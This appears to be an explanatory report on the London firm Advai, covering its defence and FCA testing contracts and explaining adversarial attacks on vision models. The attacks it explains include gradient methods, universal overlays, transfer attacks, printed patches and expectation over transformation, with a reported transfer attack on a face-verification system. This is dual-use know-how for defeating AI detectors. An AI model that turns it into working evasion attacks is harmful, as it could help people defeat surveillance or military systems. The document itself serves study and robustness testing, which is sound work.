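# Advai and the robustness testing of AI for British defence

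## Advai, its defence customers and the basic terms of testing

Advai is a London company that looks for ways to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail and tests how well they hold up. Its early work was for the British Ministry of Defence, which paid it to develop ways to fool software that recognises objects in images. The company has since supplied the ministry with the AI Model Arena, a platform for comparing models from competing suppliers. All of this work concerns a well-known weakness of AI models, which can score highly in the laboratory and still fail when conditions change or when somebody tries to make them fail.

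### The company

Advai was incorporated on 31 March 2020, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for ADVAI LTD (12540124)*, which lists its business as IT consultancy, technical testing and experimental research. The founders are David Sully, the chief executive, and Chris Jefferson, the chief technology officer. Sully was previously a British diplomat for more than ten years and worked on technology and multilateral arms control, according to his speaker's biography at the Singapore FinTech Festival. Jefferson previously worked on IT systems that manage risk in the financial sector.

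*A Look at Advai's Assurance Techniques as Listed on CDEI* (Carruthers, 2024) gives the company's own account of its origins. According to Carruthers, Sully was surprised that so many people talked about the benefits of AI with little idea of how it might go wrong. He raised this with Jefferson, and the two began building software to test and monitor individual AI systems. Carruthers writes that only the Ministry of Defence was interested in such testing at the time.

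Advai is still small. Endole's *Advai Ltd*, an extract from company filings, lists 21 employees in the year to March 2025, six more than the year before, with net assets of about £746,000 and £144,000 in the bank. The accounts omit turnover, so they don't show how much of the firm's income comes from defence. CorpSignals' *Advai Ltd*, a later extract from May 2026, lists 15 employees, which matches Endole's figure for the year to March 2024. CorpSignals warns that its numbers may be inaccurate, so 21 is probably the better figure for March 2025.

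Sully and Jefferson each own more than a quarter of the company, which has four shareholders. They are also its only current directors. A third director, Jonathan Luff, served from October 2022 to December 2025, according to Companies House's *People for ADVAI LTD (12540124)*.

The firm's motto is "We don't make AI - we break it", which Sully repeats in DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, a government case study of April 2025. Advai looks for the conditions under which an AI system fails so that its owner can repair it or keep it away from those conditions. It sells this service as three products. Advance is a consultancy exercise at the start of an engagement. Versus is a set of tools that technical staff use to attack and stress-test their models, and Insight is a dashboard that presents the results to managers. Digital Marketplace's *Advai INSIGHTS*, an entry in the catalogue from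 which British public bodies buy cloud services, lists a price of £30,000 per licence per month.

Advai also works outside defence. It takes part in a live AI testing programme at the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, and has an agreement with EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, for the computing power to stress-test generative models.

### The defence bodies

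The Ministry of Defence reaches a firm like Advai through several smaller organisations, whose names recur throughout the record.

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the ministry's research agency. Its work includes running trials that produce data for military AI. The Royal Navy (2023) supported a five-day exercise in the Solent in which Dstl used 13 vessels, several drones and more than 50 cameras and sensors to help develop systems that identify boats and the people in them. Advai has worked directly for Dstl on printed patterns that disrupt image recognition.

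The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) gave Advai its first defence funding. DASA described its job as finding and funding "exploitable innovation", and in practice it paid small firms, universities and some large contractors to develop early-stage ideas. It drew on Dstl's scientists for technical expertise, according to the government press release *Small Business Saturday*. On 1 July 2025 the ministry folded DASA into UK Defence Innovation, a larger body with a protected budget of at least £400 million a year, as that body's *A new era for Defence Innovation* explains. UK Defence Innovation has continued to run funding competitions and was briefing applicants for one on space technology in July 2026.

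The Defence AI Centre (DAIC), the customer for the Model Arena, has the different task of speeding up the adoption of AI across the armed forces. Its *Launching the AI Model Arena* (November 2025) traces the platform to earlier work in which the Royal Navy, with Advai and the Home Office's Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), tested several suppliers' models side by side. ACE helps public bodies with data problems. The ADS Group's *ACE proving value of Royal Navy's AI roadmap* places it within the Homeland Security Group. ACE's own *Proving the value of the Royal Navy’s AI roadmap* describes other naval work, on predicting when equipment will need maintenance and on countering drones.

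The ministry also names the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), a government fund for technology with national security uses, as a partner in the Model Arena. British Technology Investments is the company that invests through the fund, according to its *About us*. NSSIF's *Our priorities* includes "AI security and assurance". The fund commissions work programmes as well as investing, so its partnership in the Arena is not evidence that it owns part of Advai.

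The Ministry of Defence has its own laboratory but also pays outsiders to test AI. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) asked officials and suppliers why in 15 interviews for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. Several described outside testers as critical because defence lacks the skills and resources to do all of the work itself. Officials also wanted independent tests so that suppliers would not be judging their own products. The sample is small and some interviewees sell testing services, but the officials had no such interest and gave much the same reasons.

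### Training and scoring a detector

Much of Advai's published defence work concerns computer vision. The simplest vision model is an image classifier, which assigns one label to a whole picture. The model receives the picture as a grid of numbers, about 1.2 million for a colour image 640 pixels wide and 640 high. It combines these with its own adjustable numbers, called weights, of which there may be millions, to produce a score for each possible label. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to one, such as 0.7 for "lorry", 0.2 for "car" and 0.1 for "tree". Each share is the model's confidence in that label. A model with a confidence of 0.7 may be right more or less often than seven times in ten, so its confidence has to be checked against its actual accuracy.

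Training begins with images that people have already labelled. For each one, the training program calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer was. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct label:

loss = −ln(*p*)

If the picture shows a lorry and the model gave "lorry" 0.7, the loss is about 0.36. If it gave 0.1, the loss would be about 2.3. The program then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds of this on many thousands of images, the model assigns high confidence to the right label on most of the training pictures.

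An object detector draws boxes around things in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence score, so its loss also includes a penalty for boxes in the wrong place. In use, it generates many candidate boxes. The operator sets a detection threshold, and the software discards every box whose confidence is below it.

Suppose an army wants a detector that finds vehicles in images from a drone camera. Developers collect aerial photographs, and people draw a box around every vehicle. The developers set some of these pictures aside as held-out test data and do not use them in training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising the answers. Testers then run the finished detector on the held-out pictures and count each box it draws as correct if it overlaps a human-drawn box closely enough.

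In an invented example, the test pictures contain 1,000 vehicles. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector finds 920 of them and also draws 80 boxes around sheds, rocks and shadows. Its recall, the share of real vehicles that it finds, is 92%. Its precision, the share of its boxes that contain vehicles, is also 92%. With the threshold at 0.8, it might find only 800 vehicles and draw 20 false boxes, which would raise precision to nearly 98% but lower recall to 80%. The better setting depends on whether a missed vehicle or a false alarm does more harm.

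These figures may not hold in the field, because they depend on what the test pictures contained. For example, the detector would average 92% recall over 1,000 vehicles if it found 95% of the 900 in summer daylight and 65% of the 100 in snow or low winter sun. In a winter campaign with four in five vehicles in the difficult conditions, the same model's recall would fall to 71%.

Figures for false alarms can mislead in the same way. If every test picture contains a vehicle, the test gives little idea of how the detector behaves over empty country, where a drone spends most of its time. A detector that processes one frame a second and draws a false box in one out of every hundred empty frames will produce 36 false alarms an hour over such country. The test also gives no score for conditions missing from its pictures, such as smoke or an unfamiliar type of lorry.

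Specialists call this kind of change in the incoming data "distribution shift". It can lead to model drift, a decline in the model's performance. Karner and colleagues count both among the reasons to monitor AI after delivery as well as test it beforehand. Advai likewise tells its customers that an accuracy score holds only for the moment of the test and the data used in it. In an undated QinetiQ interview, *TechWatch Live Q&A*, Sully attributes the sudden dips that companies notice after deployment to inputs that a system has never met before. He calls the firm's remedy "chaos-testing", a search for weaknesses that does not depend on the tester guessing them in advance. His diagnosis is standard in machine learning, but the interview includes no data on how well Advai's search works.

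### Access and threat models

Unlike bad weather, an enemy will look for the one case in which the detector fails, however good its average performance. Sully's example in the DASA case study is a drone that mistakes a van for a tree or fails to detect a vehicle at all. The first failure is a wrong label. To cause the second, an attacker only has to lower the detector's confidence in the correct box from, say, 0.85 to just below the threshold.

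How easily anyone can do that depends partly on their access to the model. In a white-box test, the tester has access to the model's internals. With the weights, a tester can use the same calculation as in training, but keep the weights fixed and work out which changes to the image would raise the loss most. In a black-box test, the tester has only the model's outputs, or nothing. Advai says its black-box assessments assume no knowledge of the architecture, model or training data, and can be done through an ordinary software connection with very few inputs and outputs. It describes grades of white-box access, the fullest of which covers the model, its design and its data.

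A supplier may refuse to hand over its model's weights, which leaves the ministry with a black-box test. An enemy would normally have even less access, because he doesn't see the drone's output, but he may be able to extract the whole model from a captured drone. An attacker with full access can do at least as much damage as one without it, so a thorough white-box test gives a more cautious estimate of the model's robustness.

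Access is one part of a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In the drone example, the attacker might want one lorry to go undetected. He knows roughly what kind of detector the drone carries but has no copy of it. He can lay a printed sheet over the lorry's roof but cannot alter the image once the camera has taken it. A saboteur at the supplier who slips mislabelled pictures into the training data would require a different threat model and test. Advai's Digital Marketplace entry, *ADVAI LTD*, defines adversarial AI as manipulating or disrupting a system "using only the inputs to the system", which includes the printed sheet but not the sabotage of training data.

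A claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little unless the reader knows what it is robust against. Advai has used the word in two ways. Its general description of its services includes resistance to deliberate attack in robustness, whereas *The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025) uses "robustness" only for edge conditions and "security" for attacks.

### What the public record can establish

Of the few types of source on Advai's defence work, award notices are the most reliable but the least informative. One on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's contracts register, names Advai as the supplier and gives the value, £314,434, and the dates, January to December 2023. In place of a description it has the words "DASA Contract - Published for transparency purposes only". DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funded contracts* for 2022–23 lists an award to Advai of exactly the same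 sum, under a title about physical patches that manipulate computer vision. It is a safe inference that the two entries describe the same contract.

Some notices, including this one, come with redacted copies of the signed contract. A contract can show what a firm agreed to do and on what terms, but not whether the method worked.

The DASA case study goes further and confirms that funding began in 2020 and that Advai was finishing a second phase of the patch work directly for Dstl in spring 2025. It is also publicity for DASA's own investment. Most of its technical claims are quotations from Sully, and it gives no figure for how often a patch defeats a detector. It also dates the explosion of generative AI to 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release.

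Advai's own pages are the best source for what it offers and how it uses its terms, but a poor source for the quality of its work. In Carruthers's article, the summary of a test on a facial verification system is mostly text about language models. Advai also wrote its own catalogue entries. The £30,000 is an asking price, and doesn't show that anyone has paid it. In the same entry, Advai claims that stress testing of AI has no known market equivalents, but Karner and colleagues describe an established British market in which specialist firms, larger consultancies and AI developers sell assurance, including technical testing tools.

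DASA also publishes less detail about its awards than it used to. Until 2023 it listed each award with the firm, the project title and the value. The update log of DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funding* (2017) notes a new format starting with the last quarter of 2023–24. DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funded contracts* for that quarter gives only a total for each competition, such as £1,149,000 for a round of its open call, without naming the firms. An award to Advai could not be identified from lists in this format. Secrecy further limits what both the public and testers can learn. Karner and colleagues report that assurance firms often have limited access to the training data and operational details of the systems they are supposed to assess.

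## What the published defence contracts paid for

A buyer who worries about AI failures can pay for an attack method, a system test or a testing service. An attack method is a technique for making a whole type of model go wrong, such as software that designs patterns to hide vehicles from object detectors. A system test measures the performance of a particular model, or of several competing ones, under stated conditions. In a testing service, the supplier provides staff or a platform on a continuing basis, and the customer runs tests as new models or versions arrive. The type of purchase matters as much as its value, because a firm can deliver an excellent attack method without finding out whether any particular British system is fit to use.

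The buyers don't use these categories themselves. The last column of the table assigns them from the titles and descriptions of Advai's public-sector work.

| Date | Funder | Title or subject | Value | Deliverable | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2020 | DASA | Attack and defence methods for vision and language models | Not given in DASA's case study | Not given | Attack method, with some defence |
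| September 2022 to September 2023 | DASA, through Dstl | "One shot" adversarial attack on computer vision (ACC2029946) | £296,415 | Five items, all descriptions withheld | Attack method |
| January to December 2023 | DASA, through Dstl | Physical adversarial patches (ACC2029943) | £314,434 | Five items, all descriptions withheld | Attack method |
| Nearly complete in April 2025 | Dstl | Second phase of the patch work | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Attack method |
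| Before November 2025 | Royal Navy, with ACE; payer unclear | Side-by-side comparison of suppliers' models | No figure found | Comparative tests | System test |
| Launched by November 2025 | DAIC | AI Model Arena | No figure found | Testing platform | Testing service |
| June to July 2025 | Financial Conduct Authority | Discovery work on testing regimes | £100,000 | Options for building the regimes | Preparation for a testing service |
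| September 2025 to June 2026 | Financial Conduct Authority | AI Live Testing Support | £280,560 before VAT | Expert advice and support | Testing service |
| 2026 | Financial Conduct Authority | Project Libra | £447,620 | Testing platform connected to the regulator's own system | Testing service |

### Two contracts for attacks

Both of Advai's defence awards with published values came from the Rapid Impact category of DASA's open call, which let firms propose their own ideas. Advai won two of the seven awards in the first Rapid Impact cycle of 2022–23. The other winners included the makers of a space telescope, a laser filter for tanks and a system for spotting casualties at sea. Advai's awards totalled £610,849, about 31% of the money in that cycle. DASA (2022) told applicants that it typically expected to fund bids of £100,000 to £350,000, so both awards were towards the top of the normal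 range. Together they would pay six researchers for a year if each cost £100,000, including overheads.

Like the patch award, the one-shot award matches the value in a procurement notice to the pound. The one-shot contract ran from 5 September 2022 to 19 September 2023 (Contracts Finder, 2022). The patch contract began on 24 January 2023 (Contracts Finder, 2023), so the two overlapped for almost eight months. Bidding for both closed at noon on 27 April 2022, and Advai therefore seems to have entered the two proposals in the same round.

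The signed contracts confirm the match. Dstl's *Schedule 2* for the one-shot work lists both the procurement number on the notice, DSTL0000007342, and DASA's reference, ACC2029946. The *Schedule 2* for the patches likewise lists DSTL0000012158 and ACC2029943.

Each of these schedules also lists five numbered deliverables from Advai, with a quantity of one for each. Before publication, Dstl removed every description, delivery date and individual price, citing the Freedom of Information Act, but left the total price. It didn't state which exemption it relied on. The Act has separate exemptions for defence and commercial interests, which would imply different reasons for secrecy.

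Neither DASA nor Dstl has explained "one shot". The phrase could describe an attack that needs only one round of calculation, or one that must succeed at the first attempt because the attacker can't practise on the target. In its case study, DASA adds only that Advai's initial projects aimed to confuse AI without people noticing.

The funding category is a better guide to how finished the work had to be. ScotlandIS's *DASA*, a guide to the open call from a trade body for Scottish technology firms, describes Rapid Impact projects as ending in a demonstration at about technology readiness level 6 or 7, on a scale from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in use). End users were supposed to try the prototype on a limited scale, in the setting where they would expect to use it. If DASA held Advai to that, the deliverables probably included working software and printed patterns as well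 as reports. The end users could have been Dstl's testers or soldiers who needed to hide a vehicle.

Dstl has been far more open about some of its other work on the same problem. Its *Explainability for Vulnerability Identification in AI systems* (2022) set out a project to find the weak points of machine-vision models with explainability methods, techniques for showing why a model gave a particular answer. Dstl wanted tests on at least one object detector and at least one segmentation model, which labels every pixel. Some of the research had to use physical sensors and an off-the-shelf robot. The supplier had to cover unsuccessful as well as successful approaches in its final report, and publish all of the research in open-access, peer-reviewed journals and conferences. City, University of London won the contract for £149,717 (Contracts Finder, 2022).

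The comparison suggests that Dstl does not treat every study of weaknesses in military AI as secret, but it doesn't show that Advai's work was unusually sensitive. Dstl wrote the explainability requirement and needed bidders to read it, whereas a firm in the open call proposed its own idea and would not have wanted competitors to see the details. The university's project was also much further from use, at readiness levels 1 to 3, and Dstl asked only for proof-of-concept code.

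### The rest of the defence record

From 2020, DASA funded Advai's work on attack and defence methods for computer vision and natural language processing (AI that deals with text), but it gives no sums or formal titles for these projects in its case study. It also mentions a clearly defensive product, a system that automatically retrains models in the field, but doesn't link it to a particular contract.

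Dstl commissioned the second phase of the patch work directly. This is the closest the public record comes to a customer's assessment of the patches, since a laboratory with its own scientists is unlikely to continue work it considers worthless. But it is weak evidence that the first patches worked well, because Dstl might have continued despite poor results if the problem seemed important.

The Royal Navy's comparison of suppliers' models is the clearest example of a system test in Advai's defence work. The AI Model Arena has since turned such comparisons into an ongoing service. Advai may have used its DASA-funded attacks in both, but the published contracts don't show whether it did.

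A search under Advai's name could also miss work that it did for a larger contractor. Dstl buys some research through framework agreements, in which a lead firm can divide a task among subcontractors. In Dstl's *Serapis Tasking Form* from 2021, for example, the engineering firm Frazer-Nash Consultancy offered to research attacks against image segmentation for £81,909. Dstl asked it to itemise any subcontractors' costs, but redacted the breakdown of the work before publication. There is no sign that Advai took part, but the form shows that Dstl had other suppliers for this kind of research and that the public would not be able to see who their subcontractors were.

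Stotles, a company that republishes procurement notices, lists Advai as the supplier on a £45.6 million Met Office award under the *Framework for Applied Science Technology Engineering Requirements (FASTER)*. The weather service can use this civil framework to buy outside skills as needed. The sum appears to be the value of the whole framework, so Advai may have earned little or nothing from it.

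### Testing instruments and military capability

Judging by their titles, the two DASA awards paid for ways of attacking computer vision. Dstl may have needed these attacks to test British systems. A tester needs a well-designed printed pattern to find out whether a drone's detector can withstand one, because a badly designed pattern would make the detector look safer than it is. Advai describes its purpose similarly, comparing its attacks to crash testing, in which engineers wreck a car to learn how to build a safer one.

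Dstl has given similar reasons for other research. In the 2021 task for Frazer-Nash, it said the growing use of autonomous systems made it important to understand how attacks affect the models inside them. It added that researchers had studied attacks on image classifiers thoroughly but attacks on segmentation far less. The explainability project was even more clearly defensive. Dstl wanted rules that would protect a vision system from malicious or accidental inputs, and it named assurance as one of the main barriers to military use of AI.

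The ministry may also have been buying a capability against an opponent's AI. The same printed pattern that tests a British drone could hide a British lorry from an enemy one. Sully's description of the second phase in the DASA case study fits this use well. He says that Advai can make adversarial textures without access to a model's internals, and can make them resemble existing patterns so that they don't stand out. Both features would help a soldier, who would rarely have a copy of the enemy's model and would not want a conspicuous pattern on his vehicle. They are also useful to a tester, who may lack access to the model and should try the inconspicuous patterns an enemy would choose.

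Advai has helped to teach people how to attack AI systems. Defence Cyber Marvel is a competition in which the Army Cyber Association trains people from the armed forces, government and allied countries in cyber warfare. *Advai enlisted to teach Army Adversarial AI* (Carruthers, 2024) reports that the company acted as an examiner in the 2024 event, which had more than 1,000 participants. Participants learned how to prevent AI failures and how to provoke them, and their main target was an object detector.

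Carruthers (2024) describes the scenario at greater length in *Advai's Day Out Teaching the Military how to Exploit AI Vulnerabilities*. In it, the participants had found an enemy laptop containing object-detection and face-recognition models, which the enemy could use to identify allied bases, equipment and troops. They had to turn this discovery to their military advantage. They had an easy start, since a captured model allows a white-box attack.

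Captain Abbygayle Kirtley, one of the organisers, then demonstrated Advai's technology on stage. She set up a model to recognise several members of the audience on live video, and used Advai's method to calculate a filter to lay over the image. The model stopped recognising them, although the picture looked unchanged to a human viewer. Carruthers presents this as the moment when a general without technical training would understand why such attacks matter.

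In the demonstration, Kirtley altered the image after the camera had taken it. An attacker could do this to an enemy only by getting into the system that carries or processes the video. That might be realistic in a cyber operation, but it would not help a soldier avoid recognition by a passing drone. The soldier would need something the camera could see, such as the patches in the second DASA contract.

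Advai plays down this side of its work. Sully told Carruthers that the firm's regular business was to reduce AI failures and defend against attacks, and that the team had enjoyed "sitting on the other side of the fence for a change". Kirtley was more even-handed: she thought the same knowledge helped participants to exploit weaknesses in an opponent's AI and to secure their own. Her description fits the defence contracts better, because the ministry, not Advai, decides how to use an attack method it has bought.

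Finding a weakness does not always lead to a repair. Advai (2024) describes the available protections for machine-learning components as only partial solutions, and the contest between attackers and defenders as an arms race. If a weakness is common to many detectors and nobody can fully remove it, a method for exploiting it remains useful against an opponent even after British developers have done what they can. The ministry would then have a reason to keep the method secret, because an enemy who knew it might train models to resist it. Secrecy would also make sense if Dstl used the attacks only for testing, because a published pattern that fooled a British detector would help anyone who wanted to fool it again. The redactions in the two contracts are therefore poor evidence of whether the attacks were meant for use against opponents or only for testing.

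The most prominent public event was on 26 March 2025, when Advai demonstrated its technology to John Healey, the defence secretary, and Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, during a visit to Wellington Barracks in London. A photograph in the DASA case study shows the chief of the defence staff, Admiral Tony Radakin, with them. DASA doesn't explain what the ministers saw or whether Advai presented it as a way to test British AI or to defeat someone else's. The event is good evidence of political interest, but not evidence that the method worked outside a demonstration or that any unit had adopted it.

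Both readings are probably correct. The stated reasons for Dstl's related research are defensive, and the Army has used Advai's methods to train people in attack. The published contracts don't show how the ministry divided its interest between defence and attack, or name any British or foreign system on which Advai tried its attacks.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's contracts

Advai's work for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) shows how much more a buyer can disclose about testing. It began in the summer of 2025 with a small contract, under which the FCA (2025) paid £100,000 for about six weeks of discovery work and options for building testing and evaluation regimes. The FCA published the award notice on 30 December, more than five months after the work had ended. If defence buyers are as slow to publish, the register may not yet contain their most recent contracts with Advai.

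The larger AI Live Testing contract followed in September. Under this programme, the FCA works with financial firms preparing to use AI in live markets. FCA's *AI Live Testing Support* (2025), the invitation to bidders, asked for a single supplier to help identify the main risks in firms' systems, explore ways of evaluating particular uses of AI, and contribute to publications on the subject. The FCA received 14 tenders and assessed seven in the final stage, six of them from small or medium-sized firms. Advai's win is some evidence that its offer was competitive, though the notice doesn't show how the bids scored.

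The FCA signed the contract on 22 September 2025 for £280,560 before VAT. It ran until 19 June 2026, with an option to extend it to 17 September. The regulator said its aim was the safe and responsible adoption of AI in financial services, and that the programme would explore subjects including model metrics and possible benchmarks. The FCA bought a testing service that gave expert help with whatever systems the participating firms brought, rather than an assessment of one named model.

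Project Libra is a more technical purchase. The FCA had already used the testing tools in a proof of concept and wanted them as an on-demand, repeatable process in 2026, according to Stotles' *Project Libra*. Advai's platform would connect directly to the system the FCA was building. Developers would run light tests of stability and performance whenever they needed guidance, and full evaluations would run regularly or on request. Although the purchase covers a single system, it is still a testing service because the FCA is paying for repeated tests as that system changes.

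The regulator's description leaves out what the system does. Stotles' *Project Libra AI security support* describes a related £100,000 contract with Softcat, an IT supplier, for protection against AI-specific threats during the review of "all applications the FCA reviews". Libra may therefore help staff to assess applications from firms, although "applications" could also mean software.

Stotles gives the value of Advai's Libra contract as £447,620.40 without stating whether it includes VAT. It probably does, since removing tax at 20% leaves exactly £373,017. If it does, and the £100,000 for the discovery work excludes VAT, the FCA's three contracts come to about £754,000 before tax. That is roughly £143,000 more than the two DASA awards, but the sums for Advai's other defence work are undisclosed, so it is impossible to tell which customer has paid more overall.

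## Adversarial attacks: altered images, printed patches and textures

An adversarial attack is an input, or a change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong output. The published versions of Advai's two DASA contracts for such attacks leave out the technical content, but universities and other defence laboratories have published attacks on the same types of detector. Their results give a fair idea of what Advai could have delivered.

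### The worst small change

Take an image *x* that a model labels correctly, and call its true label *y*. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and looks for a change to the image, δ, that raises the loss as far as possible:

maximise loss(*x* + δ, *y*), while changing no pixel by more than ε

The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 2/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 2.

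*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack as minimising a loss that measures how far the attacker is from their goal. This suits object detectors because attackers can have different goals. They may want the detector to miss an object, report one that isn't there, mislabel a real one, or produce so many false boxes that it becomes too slow for live video.

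A very simple model shows how tiny changes add up. Suppose it takes a grey image of 10,000 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size is 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 2/255 and lightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of these changes lowers the score, and together they lower it by

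10,000 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.78

If the model converts its score into a confidence with the usual logistic function, this is enough to reduce a confidence of 0.60 to about 0.41. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the model no longer reports the object.

Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because its increases and decreases mostly cancel out. If all the weights were the same size, the noise would typically move the score by about 0.008, a hundredth as much as the attack. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail when an attacker makes equally small changes on purpose.

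Neural networks behave roughly linearly over small changes, although they are not linear overall. Instead of the weights, the attacker uses the gradient, a list of numbers, one for each pixel, showing how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly lighter.

### One step, many steps and one overlay for every frame

The quickest attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

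δ = ε × sign(gradient)

A neural network's gradient changes with the image, so a single large step may overshoot. Iterated attacks take many smaller steps, recalculate the gradient after each one and trim any change that exceeds ε. They need more computation but are usually more effective.

Advai has described one experiment with gradient attacks, sponsored by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The company attacked five openly available object detectors, changing each pixel by 1% of its range, slightly more than in the example above. *Uncovering the Vulnerabilities of Object Detection Models* (Carruthers, 2024) reports that DETR was the most resilient and YOLOv5 the least, with Faster R-CNN in between. Carruthers warns that the results could vary in other situations. The experiment is good evidence that Advai can carry out standard white-box attacks on digital images, the easiest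 kind of adversarial attack.

An attack on a single image is of limited use against a drone, whose camera may produce dozens of images a second. A universal perturbation is a single overlay that works on nearly all of them. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, made such overlays for military vehicles in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. They used recordings of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres, and trained a YOLOv3 detector to find the vehicles.

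They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP). Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds into one number, given here from 0 to 100, and mAP averages AP over the object types. An overlay optimised only on vehicles at 1,500 metres cut mAP by a median of more than 95% at the other distances. Another, optimised on an infantry fighting vehicle and an SUV, cut mAP by a median of more than 95% on the seven remaining vehicles. Neither overlay changed any pixel by more than 8/255.

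The attacker needed the detector's weights to make the overlay. Like Kirtley's filter, the overlay also has to be added to the video and cannot be painted on a tank.

### Attacks without the model's weights

An attacker who cannot get the target model's weights can design an attack on a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope that it transfers to the target. Models trained for similar tasks on similar images often share weaknesses, but how well an attack transfers varies widely.

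In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested image classifiers by adding patches to digital images. Other researchers had designed the patches against three older models, none of which were among those tested. The accuracy of VGG-16, a conventional network, fell from 78% to 46%, while that of ViT-B/16, which uses the newer transformer design, fell only from 85% to 83%. When Kumar and Agarwal also added random noise, VGG-16's accuracy fell to 7% or less. They conclude that noise makes patches stronger, but their accuracy table has no figures for noise alone, so it is unclear how much of the extra damage came from the combination.

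Optimising an attack against several surrogate models at once can help it transfer to other detectors. *Improving Transferability of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors Through Multi-Model Optimization* describes a truck texture designed with three YOLO detectors. The texture reduced average precision (AP) to 9.7, less than half the score for textures designed with a single model.

If an attacker can send images to the target and see its outputs, he can also search by trial and error, keeping the changes that lower its confidence. *Patch of Invisibility* describes a method of this kind that needs no gradients and uses an image generator to keep the patch looking natural. The repeated queries may reveal the attack, and some defences watch for them. Ali, Azad and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that several such defences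 are claimed to be 100% robust. But these defences were not designed to stop attacks made without earlier queries. Against an enemy drone, the attacker would usually have to rely on transferring an attack developed on another model, since the drone would not report its detections to him.

Advai has apparently used transfer attacks against a real product. In *Adversarial Attacks for Facial Verification Systems*, Philippe Bergna, a former researcher at the company, describes a test of a widely used British face-verification system. He writes that the team designed its attacks on open-source models, and that the strongest made commercial systems accept an altered image as that of a specific other person. A confidentiality agreement covers the details, and he gives no success rate.

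### What "one shot" could mean

The "one shot" in Advai's contract title could refer to several of these methods. It could mean a single round of calculation, as in the fast gradient sign method. Van Lier and colleagues use the term in a similar way, for an attack created in a single attempt, which is fast but may be less effective than an iterated one. It could also mean an attack that succeeds at the first attempt, without earlier queries, or a universal overlay, which the attacker calculates once and then uses on everything. In AI, "one-shot learning" generally means learning from a single example, so Advai might have proposed to design an attack from one picture of the target.

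Dstl's *Schedule of Requirements* for the contract does not define "one shot". The definition by van Lier and colleagues is the best outside evidence, because they also work on attacks against military vision systems. But researchers had known about single-step attacks since 2014, eight years before the contract began, so if DASA was paying for a new idea, Advai must have offered more than the textbook method. DASA said the company's initial projects aimed to confuse AI without people noticing, which fits a faint overlay better than a conspicuous patch. Such an overlay could be single-step, universal or both. The record establishes only that the work concerned an attack on computer vision that Advai called "one shot".

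### From the file to the printed sheet

A printed pattern has to work under much more varied conditions than a digital overlay does. The printer alters its colours, the camera adds blur and noise, and the angle, distance and light keep changing. A pattern that depends on exact pixel values can easily lose its effect.

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that two existing types of patch were less effective when printed than when inserted digitally. YOLOv3 detected objects with an average confidence of 0.96 without a patch, 0.55 with a digital patch and 0.88 with a printed copy placed in the scene. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 0.98, 0.77 and 0.93. Printing therefore removed at least three-quarters of the effect on both detectors.

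The usual remedy is expectation over transformation. The program simulates many viewing conditions and looks for the pattern that works best on average:

minimise the average of attacker's loss(*t*(*x* + δ), *y*) over many *t*

Here each *t* is a combination of conditions such as a particular angle, distance and brightness.

In an invented example, pattern A lowers a detector's confidence to 0.10 from directly above but leaves it at 0.85 from nine other angles. Pattern B lowers it to 0.40 from all ten angles. An attacker who tested only the view from above would choose A. The average confidence is about 0.78 for A and 0.40 for B, so an attacker using expectation over transformation would choose B, which hides the vehicle from every angle if the detection threshold is 0.5.

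Designers often add two more terms to the loss. A non-printability score penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and a total variation term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a distant camera would blur.

Simulating more conditions does not always make a patch more effective. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, added artificial snow, rain and fog while optimising a patch for car roofs. In digital tests, this patch reduced the detector's confidence by 54%, compared with 73% for a patch optimised without weather. Woo and Lee conclude that simulating weather did not help, but this depends on the measure, because the patch optimised with weather lowered the detector's mean average precision (mAP) slightly more, to 4.1 instead of 6.0.

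*AdvScene* (2026) argues that expectation over transformation improves the design of a patch but doesn't solve the problem of testing one. A handful of photographs covers only a few of the conditions a fixed patch will meet. *AdvScene* proposes testing the same patch under controlled changes of view in a digital reconstruction of a real scene.

### Physical experiments

Early studies showed that physical attacks were possible. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues found that some altered images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, a visible pattern that works on many images, even when moved or rotated. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Lohn, Khan and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, cites another well-known example, a 3D-printed turtle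 with a pattern that made a vision model misclassify it. In 2019 Simen Thys and colleagues designed a patch to hide people from the detectors used with surveillance cameras. In 2020 Richard den Hollander, who later co-wrote the TNO overlay study, worked on patches as camouflage for military assets.

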